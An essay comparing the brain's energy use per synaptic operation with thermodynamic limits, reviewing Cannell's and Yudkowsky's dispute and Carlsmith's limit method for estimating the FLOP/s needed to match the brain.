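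Light is better suited to data centres, where signals travel metres. According to Nvidia figures reported by James (2026) in *Near-packaged optics (NPO) gains ground as the industry hedges*, a link carrying 1.6 trillion bits per second uses about 30 watts with conventional plug-in optics and 9 watts with the optical parts inside the chip's package, or 19 and 6 picojoules per bit. Over 10 metres, 6 picojoules is 0.6 femtojoules per millimetre, well below Cannell's range. Over the 30 millimetres of the chiplet link, it would be about 200 femtojoules per millimetre, nearly eight times what the copper uses.

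On a chip, designers can also shorten the wires. Epoch AI's *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* adds up the minimum energy of transistors and wires in conventional chips and estimates a limit of about 5e15 FLOPs per joule at 4 bits, within a factor of about five either way. Nvidia's B200 reaches about 9e12 at that precision. By this estimate, conventional chips could become roughly 500 times as efficient without any of the low-voltage switches on Byrnes's list.

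## How close the brain comes to the limits

Cells power most of their work with ATP, a molecule that releases energy when split. One ATP molecule releases about 20 kT, or 8.6e-20 joules, according to *Cytoskeletal Signaling*, a paper on how nerve cells might store memories. Biologists count the brain's energy use in ATP molecules, so multiplying their counts by 20 gives energies in kT that can be compared with the thermodynamic limits.

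### One spike at one synapse

A spike that reaches a synapse lets calcium ions into the end of the sending fibre. The calcium makes a vesicle, a packet of the chemical glutamate, merge with the fibre's membrane and empty into the gap between the two cells. The glutamate opens channels in the receiving cell. Sodium ions flow in because the cell keeps its interior low in sodium and at a negative voltage, and this current is the signal. Afterwards, pumps push the sodium back out, and neighbouring cells collect the glutamate for reuse.

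Attwell and Laughlin added up the energy of these steps for rodents in *An energy budget for signaling in the grey matter of the brain* (2001). Their total is 164,000 ATP per vesicle, or about 3.3 million kT (1.4e-14 joules), as recorded in BioNumbers' *The sum of energy expended per vesicle of glutamate released*.

Very little of this ATP goes into the release itself. Another BioNumbers entry gives about 400 ATP for merging the vesicle with the membrane and retrieving it. *The Cost of Cortical Computation* (Lennie, 2003) puts release and recycling together at 23,000 ATP. The other 141,000 go mostly into pumping out the ions that entered the receiving cell. At three sodium ions per ATP, the rate used in *Updated energy budgets for neural computation in the neocortex and cerebellum* (Howarth, Gleeson and Attwell, 2012), roughly 400,000 ions must have entered.

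Many spikes release no vesicle. Lennie assumed that half release none, which gives an average of 82,000 ATP per arriving spike, or about 1.6 million kT (7e-15 joules).

### From one synapse to the whole cortex

Sending the spike along the fibre also takes energy. BioNumbers' *ATP usage on signaling in rodents* lists Attwell and Laughlin's figures for a whole rodent spike, which are 3.84e8 ATP for the electrical pulse and 3.28e8 for the glutamate it releases, or 1.4e10 kT together. Lennie scaled this up for human cortical cells, which have longer fibres and, by his estimate, 17,500 synapses each. He got 2.4e9 ATP per spike, which is 4.8e10 kT or 2.1e-10 joules. The currents in the receiving cells use 52% of that energy, and sending the spike down the fibre uses 33%.

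The share for the fibre is too high because earlier budgets assumed, from measurements on a giant nerve fibre in squid, that a spike lets in four times as much sodium as it needs to change the voltage. Howarth and colleagues used newer measurements from mammalian cortex, which put the ratio at only 1.24. In their revised budget for rats, the receptors of receiving cells use 50% of the cortex's signalling energy. Spikes use 21%, down from 47% in the 2001 budget, and maintaining the resting voltage uses 20%. The same correction would lower Lennie's figure to about 1.8e9 ATP, or 3.5e10 kT.

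Most of the energy the cortex uses does not depend on spikes. Lennie attributes 13% to reversing the ion flows that spikes cause and less than 2% to releasing and recycling glutamate. Maintaining resting voltages in neurons and glia (the supporting cells) takes 38%, and the rest goes to processes unrelated to signalling. Dividing the cortex's total energy use by his estimate of the number of arriving spikes gives 1.1 million ATP per arrival, about 21 million kT or 9e-14 joules.

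*Approximate invariance of metabolic energy per synapse during development in mammalian brains* (2012) gives a similar result. It estimates that a primate synapse uses 160,000 to 280,000 ATP molecules per second, which is 1.0 to 1.8 million per arriving spike at Lennie's average of 0.16 spikes per second. Both estimates start from measured glucose consumption, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent.

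A synaptic operation therefore uses about 1.6 million kT directly, or about 21 million kT including a share of the cortex's upkeep. The lower figure is a fairer test of the synapse as a device, but the higher one is a better measure of the brain as a whole because the signal depends on a sodium gradient that cells must constantly maintain.

According to *Cytoskeletal Signaling*, sending one bit of information across a chemical synapse takes about 10,000 ATP, and graded voltages or spikes take 1e6 to 1e7 ATP per bit. These figures, which trace back to Simon Laughlin's work on fly eyes, span 2e5 to 2e8 kT per bit. *The Thermodynamic Consequences of Parkinson's Disease* gives the same 10,000 ATP per bit for a synapse in a fly's retina. A fly's eye and a human cortex may differ in efficiency, but even the lowest figure is about 300,000 times Landauer's bound.

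### How much of the energy goes into computing

The cortex uses much of its energy to move information. Levy and Calvert (2021), in *Communication consumes 35 times more energy than computation in the human cortex*, divided the cortex's ATP use between communication and computation. In the definition they used, which Balasubramanian (2021) explains in *Brain power*, each nerve cell estimates some hidden quantity from its inputs and encodes the estimate in the time between its spikes. Computation is turning the inputs into that output, and communication is carrying information elsewhere without changing it, as the optic nerve does with signals from the eye.

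An earlier draft, *Computation in the human cerebral cortex uses less than 0.2 watts* (Levy and Calvert, 2020), put computation at 0.2 watts and long-distance communication at more than 20 times as much. If communication still takes about 4 watts, the published version's ratio of 35 between the two leaves roughly 0.1 watts for computation. Levy and Calvert also calculated that a cell would get the most bits per joule with about 2,000 successful inputs. This is close to the number they derived from data, which gives their definition some support.

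The ratio of 35 is uncertain because it depends on what counts as computation. Howarth and colleagues' budget assigns half of all signalling energy to the receiving side of synapses, and if that half counted as computation, communication and computation would use nearly equal amounts of energy. Levy and Calvert's figure for computation is also far from any physical limit, since they estimate that a neuron uses about 1e8 times the theoretical minimum energy per bit.

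Levy, Berger and Fleidervish (2014), in *Neural Computation at the Thermal Limit*, had tried to explain that gap by drawing the boundary differently. They considered a cell with a membrane capacitance of 300 picofarads that fires after its voltage rises by 16 millivolts. Charging the membrane by that much takes about 2.7e-13 joules. If each spike carries 6 bits, that is about 17 million times Landauer's bound per bit, and they thought that including leakage and inhibition (inputs that hold the cell back) would raise this figure about a hundredfold.

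Levy and colleagues then compared a single input with thermal noise. If 5,000 arriving spikes together raise the voltage by 16 millivolts, each contributes 3.2 microvolts on average. By the kT/C formula, thermal noise on the same membrane is 3.8 microvolts. An average input is about the size of the noise, so they concluded that in this sense the cell computes near the thermal limit.

But the cell responds to the sum of its inputs, and a rise of 16 millivolts is more than 4,000 times the noise. By the rule CV² = 12 kT × 4^b, this membrane stores enough energy for about 10 bits of precision, while Carlsmith cites one estimate of 6 to 7 bits for the membrane voltage. Thermal noise on the membrane therefore does not limit the cell's precision. Random synaptic failures are a more likely cause of the limit.

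Levy and colleagues' second argument concerns the sodium channels that start a spike. These sit where the outgoing fibre leaves the cell body, and the charge that moves when they open is about 0.002% of the charge on the whole membrane. If opening the channels is the computation, then 99.998% of the synaptic energy goes into communication within the cell. The last channel part to move before the cell fires takes about 4.9 kT. They conjecture that this one event provides most of the spike's 6 bits, which would put it near Landauer's bound. (They give its energy as 5.6 times kT ln 2, but 4.9 kT is 7.1 times.)

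This makes the computation appear to use little energy by leaving out nearly everything it depends on. The moment at which the last channel opens carries information only because thousands of earlier inputs brought the cell close to firing. Still, the numbers help explain where a synapse's energy goes. If half of all arriving spikes fail, each successful one must add 6.4 microvolts, which takes about 12,000 charges on a 300-picofarad membrane. That is only 3% of the roughly 400,000 ions that entered at the synapse. Leakage and inhibition would have to account for the rest.

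### How precisely a synapse is set

Bartol, Bromer and colleagues (2015), in *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity*, measured the precision of synapses without stimulating them. They reconstructed a block of rat hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory, about 6 micrometres across from electron-microscope images. In a few places, one sending fibre made two synapses on the same branch of the same receiving cell, so both synapses had received the same spikes on both sides. If experience sets a synapse's strength, the two should be equally strong, and any difference between them shows how imprecise the process is.

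Bartol and colleagues compared the sizes of synapses because size closely tracks strength. Across 17 pairs, some from two other rats, the typical variation within a pair was 8.3%, while the largest synapses were 60 times the size of the smallest. They counted two sizes as distinguishable if an ideal observer would tell them apart 69% of the time, which gives 26 sizes across the range, or 4.7 bits. A stricter standard of 76% gives 23 sizes, or 4.5 bits. Seventeen pairs from one brain region is a small sample, though a separate reconstruction of mouse cortex also found that such pairs match in size.

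This is the precision with which a synapse stores its strength. A single spike reveals much less of it, because the synapse either releases a vesicle or does not. If it releases one with probability p, the average over n spikes has a relative error of

√((1 − p)/(np)).

Reducing the random variation in transmitter release to 8.3% requires averaging over 145 spikes when the release probability p is 0.5 and 1,306 when p is 0.1. At one spike per second, that takes about two and a half minutes and 22 minutes. Bartol and colleagues suggest that synapses do this kind of averaging when they adjust their strength, through enzymes that add up calcium signals over minutes to hours.

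A synaptic release that either happens or fails conveys at most one bit. Reading a synapse's strength to 4.7 bits would take at least 145 spikes, or about 2.4e8 kT, which is nearly 30,000 times the noise-limited energy of one 4.7-bit value. A neuron seldom needs to read one synapse so precisely, because it sums inputs from thousands of synapses and their independent errors partly cancel.

### One order of magnitude or six

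The dispute over how close the brain is to the limits began with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who argues that advanced AI is likely to kill everyone. According to Cannell, Yudkowsky estimated in late 2021 that the brain was about six orders of magnitude from the thermodynamic limits. Cannell replied in a 2023 post, *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom*, that Yudkowsky had misunderstood Landauer's bound and overlooked that synapses are analog multipliers, which need far more energy than simple switches.

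*Brain Efficiency* contains the calculation behind that reply. Cannell treats each synaptic operation as an 8-bit analog multiplication that needs about 100,000 charge carriers at 0.1 electronvolts each, which gives a minimum of 0.1 to 1 watt for all the brain's synapses. He adds up to about 1 watt for wiring, using the disputed tile model, and compares the total with the roughly 10 watts he takes the brain to use. He concludes that the brain is probably within about an order of magnitude of the limit for a machine of its size. He allows for a gap of a few orders of magnitude from the limit for a smaller machine with shorter wires.

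The result depends mainly on the 8-bit figure, which Cannell chose for several reasons. Artificial networks seem to need 5 to 8 bits per weight to learn well, though they can run with fewer. Hippocampal synapses average about 5 bits, but he argues that the more precise ones use most of the energy because energy rises as 4^b. He adds that his 100,000 carriers match estimates of how many ions cross the membrane at a typical synapse.

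None of these reasons establishes that each signal has 8 bits. Learning needs precision in the stored weight, which a synapse can build up over many spikes. Bartol and colleagues found that small synapses matched their partners as closely as large ones did, so their data show no sign of a highly precise minority. The similarity in ion counts does need explaining, since the 400,000 ions implied by Attwell and Laughlin's budget are within a factor of four of Cannell's number. But a synapse might need that many ions just to affect a distant cell body through a leaky branch.

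A better argument for 8 bits comes from the spacing of the 26 sizes. Each is about 17% larger than the one below it, so the steps between small synapses are tiny compared with the full range. A wire with the same noise at every level would need about 360 evenly spaced levels, or 8.5 bits, to keep the smallest sizes apart. Synapses probably don't need that many, because the variation Bartol and colleagues measured is proportional to synapse size.

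The table compares a synapse's energy use with the minimum energies from earlier sections. The third column is based on the 1.6 million kT that an arriving spike uses directly, and the last column on the 21 million kT that includes upkeep.

| Assumed minimum for one synaptic operation | Minimum, in kT | Direct energy as a multiple | With upkeep |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit analog signal, energy discarded | 786,000 | 2 | 27 |
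| 8-bit analog signal, Cannell's carriers | 370,000 | 4 | 57 |
| 8-bit digital multiplication, 1 eV per erased bit, no wires | 19,000 | 85 | 1,100 |
| 5-bit analog signal, energy discarded | 12,300 | 130 | 1,700 |
| 8-bit digital multiplication, Landauer's bound at every erasure | 355 | 4,600 | 59,000 |
| Share of an 8-bit sum of 10,000 products in step | 79 | 21,000 | 270,000 |
| 8-bit digital multiplication, erasing only its inputs | 11 | 150,000 | 1.9 million |
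| Share of a sum with random signs and an SNR of 1 | 1 | 1.6 million | 21 million |

Cannell's and Yudkowsky's figures can both come from the same measurements of the brain. If a synapse computes at 8 bits and its signals are discarded, its energy use is within one or two orders of magnitude of the minimum. Lowering the precision to 5 bits divides the minimum by 64. Letting 10,000 inputs share the precision of one output divides it by up to another 10,000, but only when the products add in step. The gap reaches six orders of magnitude when the minimum is near kT, as it is for very noisy sums or for a digital multiplier that erases only its inputs. Cannell's quotation of Yudkowsky includes no calculation, so it is unclear which of these cases, if any, Yudkowsky had in mind.

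In *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, DaemonicSigil objected that nothing in physics requires a multiplication to be analog. That objection leads to the digital row, which has a minimum of 11 kT. He also considered whether the brain might need the noise in analog signals. He argued that needing it would improve energy efficiency, because a machine can gain energy by taking in a random bit from its surroundings, just as it uses energy to erase one.

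Cannell answered that this ignored how to build the multiplier and wire up its parts. His limit covers only conventional irreversible machines, so he argued that Yudkowsky either meant those machines and was wrong, or meant reversible ones and agreed with him about the rest.

Cannell is right to count the brain among the conventional machines. Sodium ions that flow into a cell give up their energy as heat, and the pumps have to use new ATP to move them back. The minimum energy for conventional hardware also depends on precision, so the brain's distance from the limit does too. At 5 bits, the precision best supported by measurements, a synapse uses about 130 times the minimum, or 1,700 times if upkeep is included. Fan-in would widen the gap. For the brain to be within one order of magnitude of the limit, its synaptic signals would have to be more precise than any measured so far.

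*High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain*, a recent paper, claims that the brain is even closer to a much lower limit, at 1.26 times Landauer's bound, or 79% efficiency. The calculation starts from the paper's own maximum of 6.2e18 FLOP/s, which would require 2.37 watts at Landauer's bound, and compares that power with the roughly 3 watts that the brain uses for computing and communication. Neuroscience News' *How the Brain Achieves 79% Energy Efficiency* reports that the work has since appeared in *National Science Review*.

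The figure of 2.37 watts implies 128 erased bits per FLOP, the number of bits in two 64-bit inputs, although a synapse stores fewer than 5. The same calculation at 1e15 FLOP/s would put the brain nearly 8,000 times above the bound. The paper also treats the high efficiency as evidence for its estimate of the brain's computing power, but the efficiency is derived from that estimate, so the argument is circular.

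### What it would mean for AI

Cannell asks how far hardware could improve after matching the brain because the answer affects the speed of AI "takeoff", the transition from AI that matches humans to AI that far surpasses them. He equates six orders of magnitude of improvement with perhaps two decades of progress at the usual rate, but AI systems that improved their own hardware might get there much sooner. If hardware had little room left to improve, takeoff would be slower.

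He applies the same reasoning to speed. He estimates that an artificial brain running at the brain's own pace, about a thousand steps per second, would use about 10 watts. Power rises in proportion to speed, so a million steps per second would take about 10 kilowatts and a billion about 10 megawatts. At 10 megawatts, a machine the size of a brain would have a surface hotter than the sun's. Memory is another obstacle. He estimated that a single 2021 graphics chip could do enough arithmetic for a brain-sized network but had less than a thousandth of the memory needed. Holding one network would take about a thousand chips, which could then run about a thousand copies of it.

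The inference holds only if the brain is near the limit for conventional hardware, and the evidence on precision suggests it is not. Epoch AI's estimate of that limit, about 5e15 4-bit FLOPs per joule, also leaves room for the brain to be well below it. At that efficiency, 20 watts would supply 1e17 FLOP/s, 100 times the 1e15 that Carlsmith thinks is probably enough to match the brain.

Commenters under DaemonicSigil's post objected more generally that AI developers need not care much about energy per operation because they can make more chips. Cannell replied in 2023 that this takes time and money, that performance rises more slowly than spending, and that Nvidia did not yet make a million high-end chips a year. Nvidia's output has grown a great deal since. Cannell's limit also applies to computation per joule, and a machine can use far more energy than a brain. A data centre that draws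 100 megawatts uses as much power as 5 million brains, so power would not limit it to one brain's computing performance even if its chips were no more efficient than the brain.

In other replies, commenters suggested new kinds of hardware, including reversible logic, optical links and computers grown from living brain tissue. One argued that AI systems able to design much better hardware for themselves would be enough for a fast takeoff, regardless of progress in software. Cannell thinks all of these are far from practical. He said he was not trying to show that no future technology could ever beat the brain by a wide margin. He compared himself to someone checking that the next nuclear test will not ignite the atmosphere, who doesn't have to prove that no bomb ever could. According to one sympathetic reader, he was arguing against a specific scenario in which an AI rewrites itself during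 training, on the same hardware, and becomes far more capable than humans within hours or days.

Energy limits have little bearing on the software part of that scenario. They limit the energy of each operation, but a better algorithm can reach the same result with fewer operations. Cannell agrees that his case on software is "softer and less quantitative". It rests on his claim to have predicted early on that simply making neural networks larger would work, and on his view that the brain's algorithms are already fairly efficient. A critic in the same thread replied that his detailed evidence for efficient algorithms came mostly from vision and showed little about general reasoning. Cannell expects smooth but very rapid progress that culminates around 2048, so he and Yudkowsky disagree mainly about how suddenly the change would come.

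## Which brain-compute estimates the limits exclude

Carlsmith's limit method uses Landauer's bound and the brain's 20 watts to set a maximum on the FLOP/s needed to match the brain. Other physical limits are too loose to help. For example, the physicist Seth Lloyd calculated in 2000 that a one-kilogram computer could perform at most 5e50 operations per second, and its memory would resemble a thermonuclear explosion.

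### From erased bits to FLOP/s

At 310 kelvin, 20 watts can erase about 7e21 bits per second. To convert this into FLOP/s, Carlsmith needs to know how many bits each FLOP erases. A FLOP combines two n-bit numbers into one, so a machine that saves neither input erases at least n bits. Real multiplier circuits also erase their intermediate results, which brings the total to about 512 bits for an 8-bit multiplication. Ordinary chips erase roughly one bit each time a transistor switches, and an 8-bit multiplier has about 3,000 transistors.

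He also tries a conversion based on ATP. The brain can split at most about 2e20 ATP molecules per second, so if a FLOP's worth of useful computation takes at least one molecule, the brain can do at most on the order of 1e20 FLOP/s. In Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Paul Christiano, Fall 2019-Spring 2020*, Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, was willing to bet that each FLOP's worth takes at least 10 molecules.

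| Assumption about one 8-bit FLOP | Maximum FLOP/s on 20 watts |
|---|---|
| Erases 1 bit | 7e21 |
| Erases 8 bits | about 1e21 |
| Uses 1 ATP | 1e20 to 2e20 |
| Uses 10 ATP | 1e19 to 2e19 |
| Erases 512 bits, as in an efficient digital multiplier | 1e19 |
| Erases 3,000 bits, one for each transistor | 2e18 |

Every figure in the table is above 1e17, the top of Carlsmith's main range. The method could therefore exclude only outliers, such as the 1e20 he got by scaling up a model of the primate retina and the 1e21 implied by Beniaguev's network.

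*Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) reaches a similar conclusion with different numbers. It estimates that the brain performs 1e16 calculations per second on 10 watts, or 1e-15 joules each, and puts the Landauer minimum for 10-bit arithmetic at about 1e-18 joules. But its own formula, in which a 10-bit operation erases between 10 and about 33 bits, gives a minimum of only 3e-20 to 1e-19 joules. The brain's energy per calculation is therefore at least 10,000 times the minimum, so the paper's conclusion that physics does not forbid an equivalent machine holds by a wider margin than its figures suggest.

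### Bricks, mortar and reversible steps

Carlsmith does not consider the limit method airtight, and he uses an analogy to explain why. Suppose each brick in a bridge needs a pound of mortar, and an old bridge contains at most 100,000 pounds of mortar. If the old bridge is brick, 100,000 bricks are enough to build a new one, but if it is steel, the number of bricks needed can't be inferred from the amount of mortar. Mortar stands for bit erasures and bricks for FLOPs, and nobody knows whether the brain computes with anything like FLOPs.

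Some computations also need many FLOPs but no erasures. Factoring the product of two primes can take enormous amounts of arithmetic, but it loses no information because the product determines the primes. Christiano gives an example closer to the brain. If proteins could multiply a list of numbers by a large matrix directly, Landauer's principle would require the multiplication to be reversible, but reversible matrices are as useful in neural networks as other matrices. He concludes that the energy needed to erase bits cannot by itself limit the FLOP/s required to match the brain.

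Physicists disagree about how much energy reversible logic can save. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert, January 24, 2020*, Wolpert, of the Santa Fe Institute, argues that reusing a reversible computer means erasing its old input and everything it stored along the way, which cancels the saving. In Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel, Spring 2020*, Riedel, a physicist at NTT Research, points out that most interesting computations use far more intermediate memory than input and output, and a reversible machine does not have to erase the intermediate values. The method he cites for making a computation reversible slows it by a factor of two to three at worst. Riedel's argument is stronger for long computations. But a single neuron receives thousands of signals and sends out one, so the inputs make up most of the data and the saving would be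 small.

The limit method therefore also depends on the claims that each useful operation in the brain erases at least one bit on average and that one FLOP is enough to reproduce such an operation.

### Does useful computation erase a bit per FLOP?

Riedel expects almost any computation useful to an animal to contain many irreversible steps. When someone throws a rock at your head, trillions of photons carry the rock's position and speed to your eye, and your brain has to reduce them to a choice between dodging left and dodging right, discarding nearly all the incoming information. Software that people write for their own purposes also erases bits constantly. Jared Kaplan, then a physicist at Johns Hopkins University, says in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Jared Kaplan, January 23, 2020* that computers usually erase about one bit per operation, because they seldom do many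 complicated things with a bit before discarding it. Carlsmith notes that if a nerve cell's voltage carries information, the cell erases some of it whenever the voltage resets.

These arguments show that the brain probably erases many bits, but they are less convincing about the number of bits erased per FLOP, especially for neural networks. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs takes a million MACs, or two million FLOPs. An analog machine that erased only its 8-bit inputs would erase 8,000 bits, one for every 250 FLOPs. The brain is similar in that each spike reaches thousands of synapses. Christiano estimates that a spike carries about 10 bits, so the brain could in principle perform hundreds of synaptic operations per erased bit.

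Arguments about the brain's physical machinery are more persuasive. Christiano says that in a reversible computer, every moving part that could affect the result has to end up in the right state without the machine spending energy to put it there. He thinks a brain that managed this would be far more impressive than any other biological machinery he knows of. Riedel points out that the nerves that make a leg kick use far more energy than the bound requires for the few bits they carry. Kaplan argues that diffusion, which the brain uses to carry signals across synapses, always increases entropy. He also argues that a system that enlarges its signal to overcome noise cannot be thermodynamically reversible. This is true of synapses, where the ions lose their energy as heat, but not of all systems, because an energy-recovering circuit can take back most of the energy of a large signal.

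The brain's measured energy use is evidence against its performing more than one FLOP per kT ln 2, and this evidence requires no assumption about logic. An arriving spike directly uses about 1.6 million kT, so each one would have to be worth more than two million FLOPs. Carlsmith's generous allowance is 100. He recognises that this argument does not rely on Landauer's principle, and that kT ln 2 therefore has no special status as the energy to assign to a FLOP.

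The experts broadly accept the limit, but with different degrees of confidence. Kaplan calls it a "very reasonable loose upper bound" but thinks the true figure is far lower, and compares the calculation to using the world's population to limit the number of fraudulent votes in an American election. Wolpert accepts it as a first pass but says a rigorous version would be a large research project, because Landauer's principle applies to falls in entropy at each step of a calculation, whereas the brain constantly takes in new inputs and its total entropy hardly changes. Still, he thinks anyone who believes matching the brain takes much more than 1e22 FLOP/s must answer the argument.

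Michael Frank, a reversible-computing specialist, is the most cautious. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Michael Frank, January 22, 2020*, he says that chemical reactions near equilibrium might do useful computation using less than kT of energy per step, and that nobody has evidence for or against this. But he would initially assume that such effects add little to the computation needed to simulate a brain.

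### Treating the maximum as an estimate

Some authors go further and use Landauer's bound to estimate what the brain does. *Computational capacity of pyramidal neurons in the cerebral cortex* (2020) divides the 3.7 watts it assigns to spiking by the bound and gets 1.2e21 elementary operations per second. This assumes that all of that energy goes to operations that each use the minimum the bound allows. The paper suggests that the operations could be protons moving between charged sites in ion channels, but no experiment shows that the brain computes this way. The result is a maximum for 3.7 watts and gives no reason to think the brain comes near it.

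Tkachenko's range of 1e15 to 1e19 bits per second, from the first version of his paper, has a similar weakness, since little supports it except the limits on either side. It also looks higher than it is because it is in bits rather than FLOP. The same paper equates the world's computing power of 1e24 bits per second with 1e22 FLOP/s, or 100 bits per FLOP. At that rate, his range is 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP/s, the same as Carlsmith's.

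Tkachenko kept the range in *Thermodynamic bounds on energy use in Deep Neural Networks* (2025), a retitled version of the paper. The 2026 revision omits both the range and the minimum energy per switching unit that the lower limit depended on.

### The noise limit at three precisions

Carlsmith gives little weight to the maximum of 1e19 FLOP/s because analog multipliers may be much more efficient than digital ones. He cites Sarpeshkar's count of 4 to 8 transistors for an analog 8-bit multiplication, against 3,000 for a digital one. But using fewer transistors does not imply a lower minimum energy. At 8 bits, an analog machine that discards its signals needs over 2,000 times as much energy as digital multiplication at Landauer's bound, so its maximum FLOP/s is much lower.

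The table gives the power needed if every operation produces its own analog value and the machine then discards the signal energy. "Fails" means this power exceeds 20 watts.

| Operations per second | 8 bits | 5 bits | 2 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1e13 | 0.03 W | 0.0005 W | 0.000008 W |
| 1e15 | 3.4 W | 0.05 W | 0.0008 W |
| 1e17 | 340 W, fails | 5.3 W | 0.08 W |
| 1e20 | 340 kW, fails | 5.3 kW, fails | 82 W, fails |
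| Maximum on 20 W | 6e15 | 4e17 | 2e19 |

Carlsmith's central figure of 1e15 passes at all three precisions, and 1e17 fails only at 8 bits. An estimate of 1e20 fails even at 1 bit, where it would take slightly more than 20 watts. Counting a MAC as two FLOPs halves every power in the table but doesn't change which estimates pass at 2 bits or more.

*High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* puts the brain's computing power at 6.2e18 FLOP/s. That would need 21 kilowatts at 8 bits of precision and 330 watts at 5 bits, and would fit within the brain's 20 watts only below 3 bits. The paper also puts the brain's storage capacity at 7.5e18 bytes. Even with 1e15 synapses, that is 60,000 bits per synapse, whereas Bartol and colleagues measured 4.7.

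The limits are stricter if only part of the brain's energy goes into computation. If communication takes 95% and leaves 1 watt, the limits exclude an estimate of 1e15 at 8 bits and an estimate of 1e17 at both 8 and 5 bits. The 95% figure depends on where one draws the line between communication and computation, so these exclusions are less secure.

### How shared sums reopen the excluded cases

The table above overstates the energy for a weighted sum because it applies the stated precision to each product, when only the total has to be that precise. The next table recalculates the four failures with the stated precision applied to the total. When the signs are random, the precision is relative to the total's typical size.

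| Excluded case | Separate values | Sum with random signs | Sum of 10,000 products in step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1e17 at 8 bits | 340 W | 28 W | 0.03 W |
| 1e20 at 8 bits | 340 kW | 28 kW | 34 W |
| 1e20 at 5 bits | 5.3 kW | 440 W | 0.5 W |
| 1e20 at 2 bits | 82 W | 6 W | 0.008 W |

At 8 bits, 1e17 operations per second is now barely excluded if the products have random signs and easily allowed if they reinforce one another. Lower output precision also reduces the power needed. At 5 bits, a sum with random signs would need only 0.4 watts for the same rate. Using the noise limit to exclude 1e17 therefore requires showing that the brain's outputs have 8 bits of precision and that its inputs mostly cancel, and no measurement shows either.

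Sharing also brings 1e20 within the energy budget in some cases, but the estimate then conflicts with the biology. With 10,000 inputs per sum, 1e20 operations per second make 1e16 sums per second, or 100,000 for each of the brain's 1e11 neurons. A neuron fires about once a second or less, and a synapse's response lasts milliseconds, so most of the computation would have to happen inside neurons in some form that nobody has observed. Kaplan finds this implausible because neurons are similar across species, and he doubts that animals with very few neurons have large amounts of hidden computation in each one. At 1e17, the figure is 100 sums per neuron per second, which does not require anything so exotic.

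### FLOP/s and synaptic operations measure different things

A computer's FLOP/s rating measures work that someone can check from outside. A machine rated at a million FLOP/s can take in a million pairs of numbers and return a million correct results every second. A count of synaptic operations measures events inside the brain, and it would not correspond to any particular amount of finished work even if every operation were necessary and as efficient as physics allows. Carlsmith notes that multiplying two 32-bit numbers in your head uses a great many spikes but amounts to one FLOP. If the multiplication took five minutes, the brain would use about 6,000 joules and, by the computer's measure, perform far less than one FLOP/s.

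*More than MACs* (2025) estimates that the brain performs 3.5 to 35 trillion synaptic operations per joule, based on 20 watts, 0.7 spikes per second and 1e14 to 1e15 synapses. It reports that most of 170 AI accelerators fall below even the lower figure. Nvidia's B200 performs about 4.5 trillion 4-bit MACs per joule, which is within that range. The chip would be roughly as efficient as a brain if one synaptic operation were equivalent to one 4-bit MAC. If a synaptic operation were equivalent to 100 FLOPs, Carlsmith's high allowance, the chip's efficiency relative to the brain would be 50 times lower.

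*Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) argues that efficiency comparisons are meaningful only if they state what the system includes, how much noise it tolerates, over what period it runs and resets, and which energy uses count. Riedel and Frank would both prefer to count logic operations instead of FLOPs, because logic operations relate more directly to erased bits. That would improve the limit method, but we would still not know how many logic operations a synapse is equivalent to.

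The objection doesn't refute Carlsmith's estimates as answers to his own question, but it undermines their use as counts of physical steps. His figure of 1e17 FLOP/s is based on only 1e15 arriving spikes per second. If each spike causes one analog response, the brain needs 3.4 watts at 8 bits instead of 340, so the limits don't exclude the estimate.

### What the limits cap

Landauer's bound does not limit analog computing to rates far below the estimates of the brain's computing power. It sets no minimum energy for an analog multiplication. It does apply to clearing a stored 8-bit value, but 20 watts is enough for about 8e20 clearings per second, more than 8,000 times the top of Carlsmith's range. Thermal noise sets a lower maximum, but only for machines that discard their signals. Even at 8 bits without sharing, that maximum is above Carlsmith's central estimate.

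The brain discards its signals, so the noise limit applies to it, but the limit restricts the number of physical events. The brain's 1e13 to 1e15 synaptic operations per second are within that limit at every precision in the table. The brain's biology sets a tighter limit. At about 7e-15 joules per arriving spike, 20 watts could power at most 3e15 spike arrivals per second, even if the brain spent energy on nothing else.

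A conventional analog machine that imitates the brain synapse by synapse faces the same noise limit, though its builders can give it more power or recover some of the signal energy. How the machine imitates the brain matters more. Wolpert points out that the brain performs some operations directly through its chemistry, which a silicon computer might need a great deal of computation to simulate. Sandberg and Bostrom's estimates for detailed emulation reach 1e22 FLOP/s for the electrical behaviour of cells and 1e25 for their chemistry. At 8 erased bits per FLOP, the first would need at least 240 watts and the second at least 240 kilowatts. A conventional digital emulation at that level of detail could not run on the brain's power.

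None of these limits caps the computation of a machine that only has to match the brain's abilities, because it could use different algorithms and far fewer operations. Carlsmith stresses that his methods do not establish the minimum FLOP/s needed. Christiano doubts that the minimum is far below what the brain uses. Across a wide enough range of tasks, he expects the brain's method to be within a factor of 10 to 100 of the best possible one on at least some of them.

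Christiano also estimates that the brain sends about 1e9 bytes per second over long distances and 1e11 over short ones. The V100 graphics chip moves 3e11 bytes per second to other chips and 1e12 to and from its own memory. If computing power scaled with communication, the brain would have no more than the V100's 1e14 FLOP/s. He gives this argument only some weight, since the balance between computing and communication differs widely even among computers.
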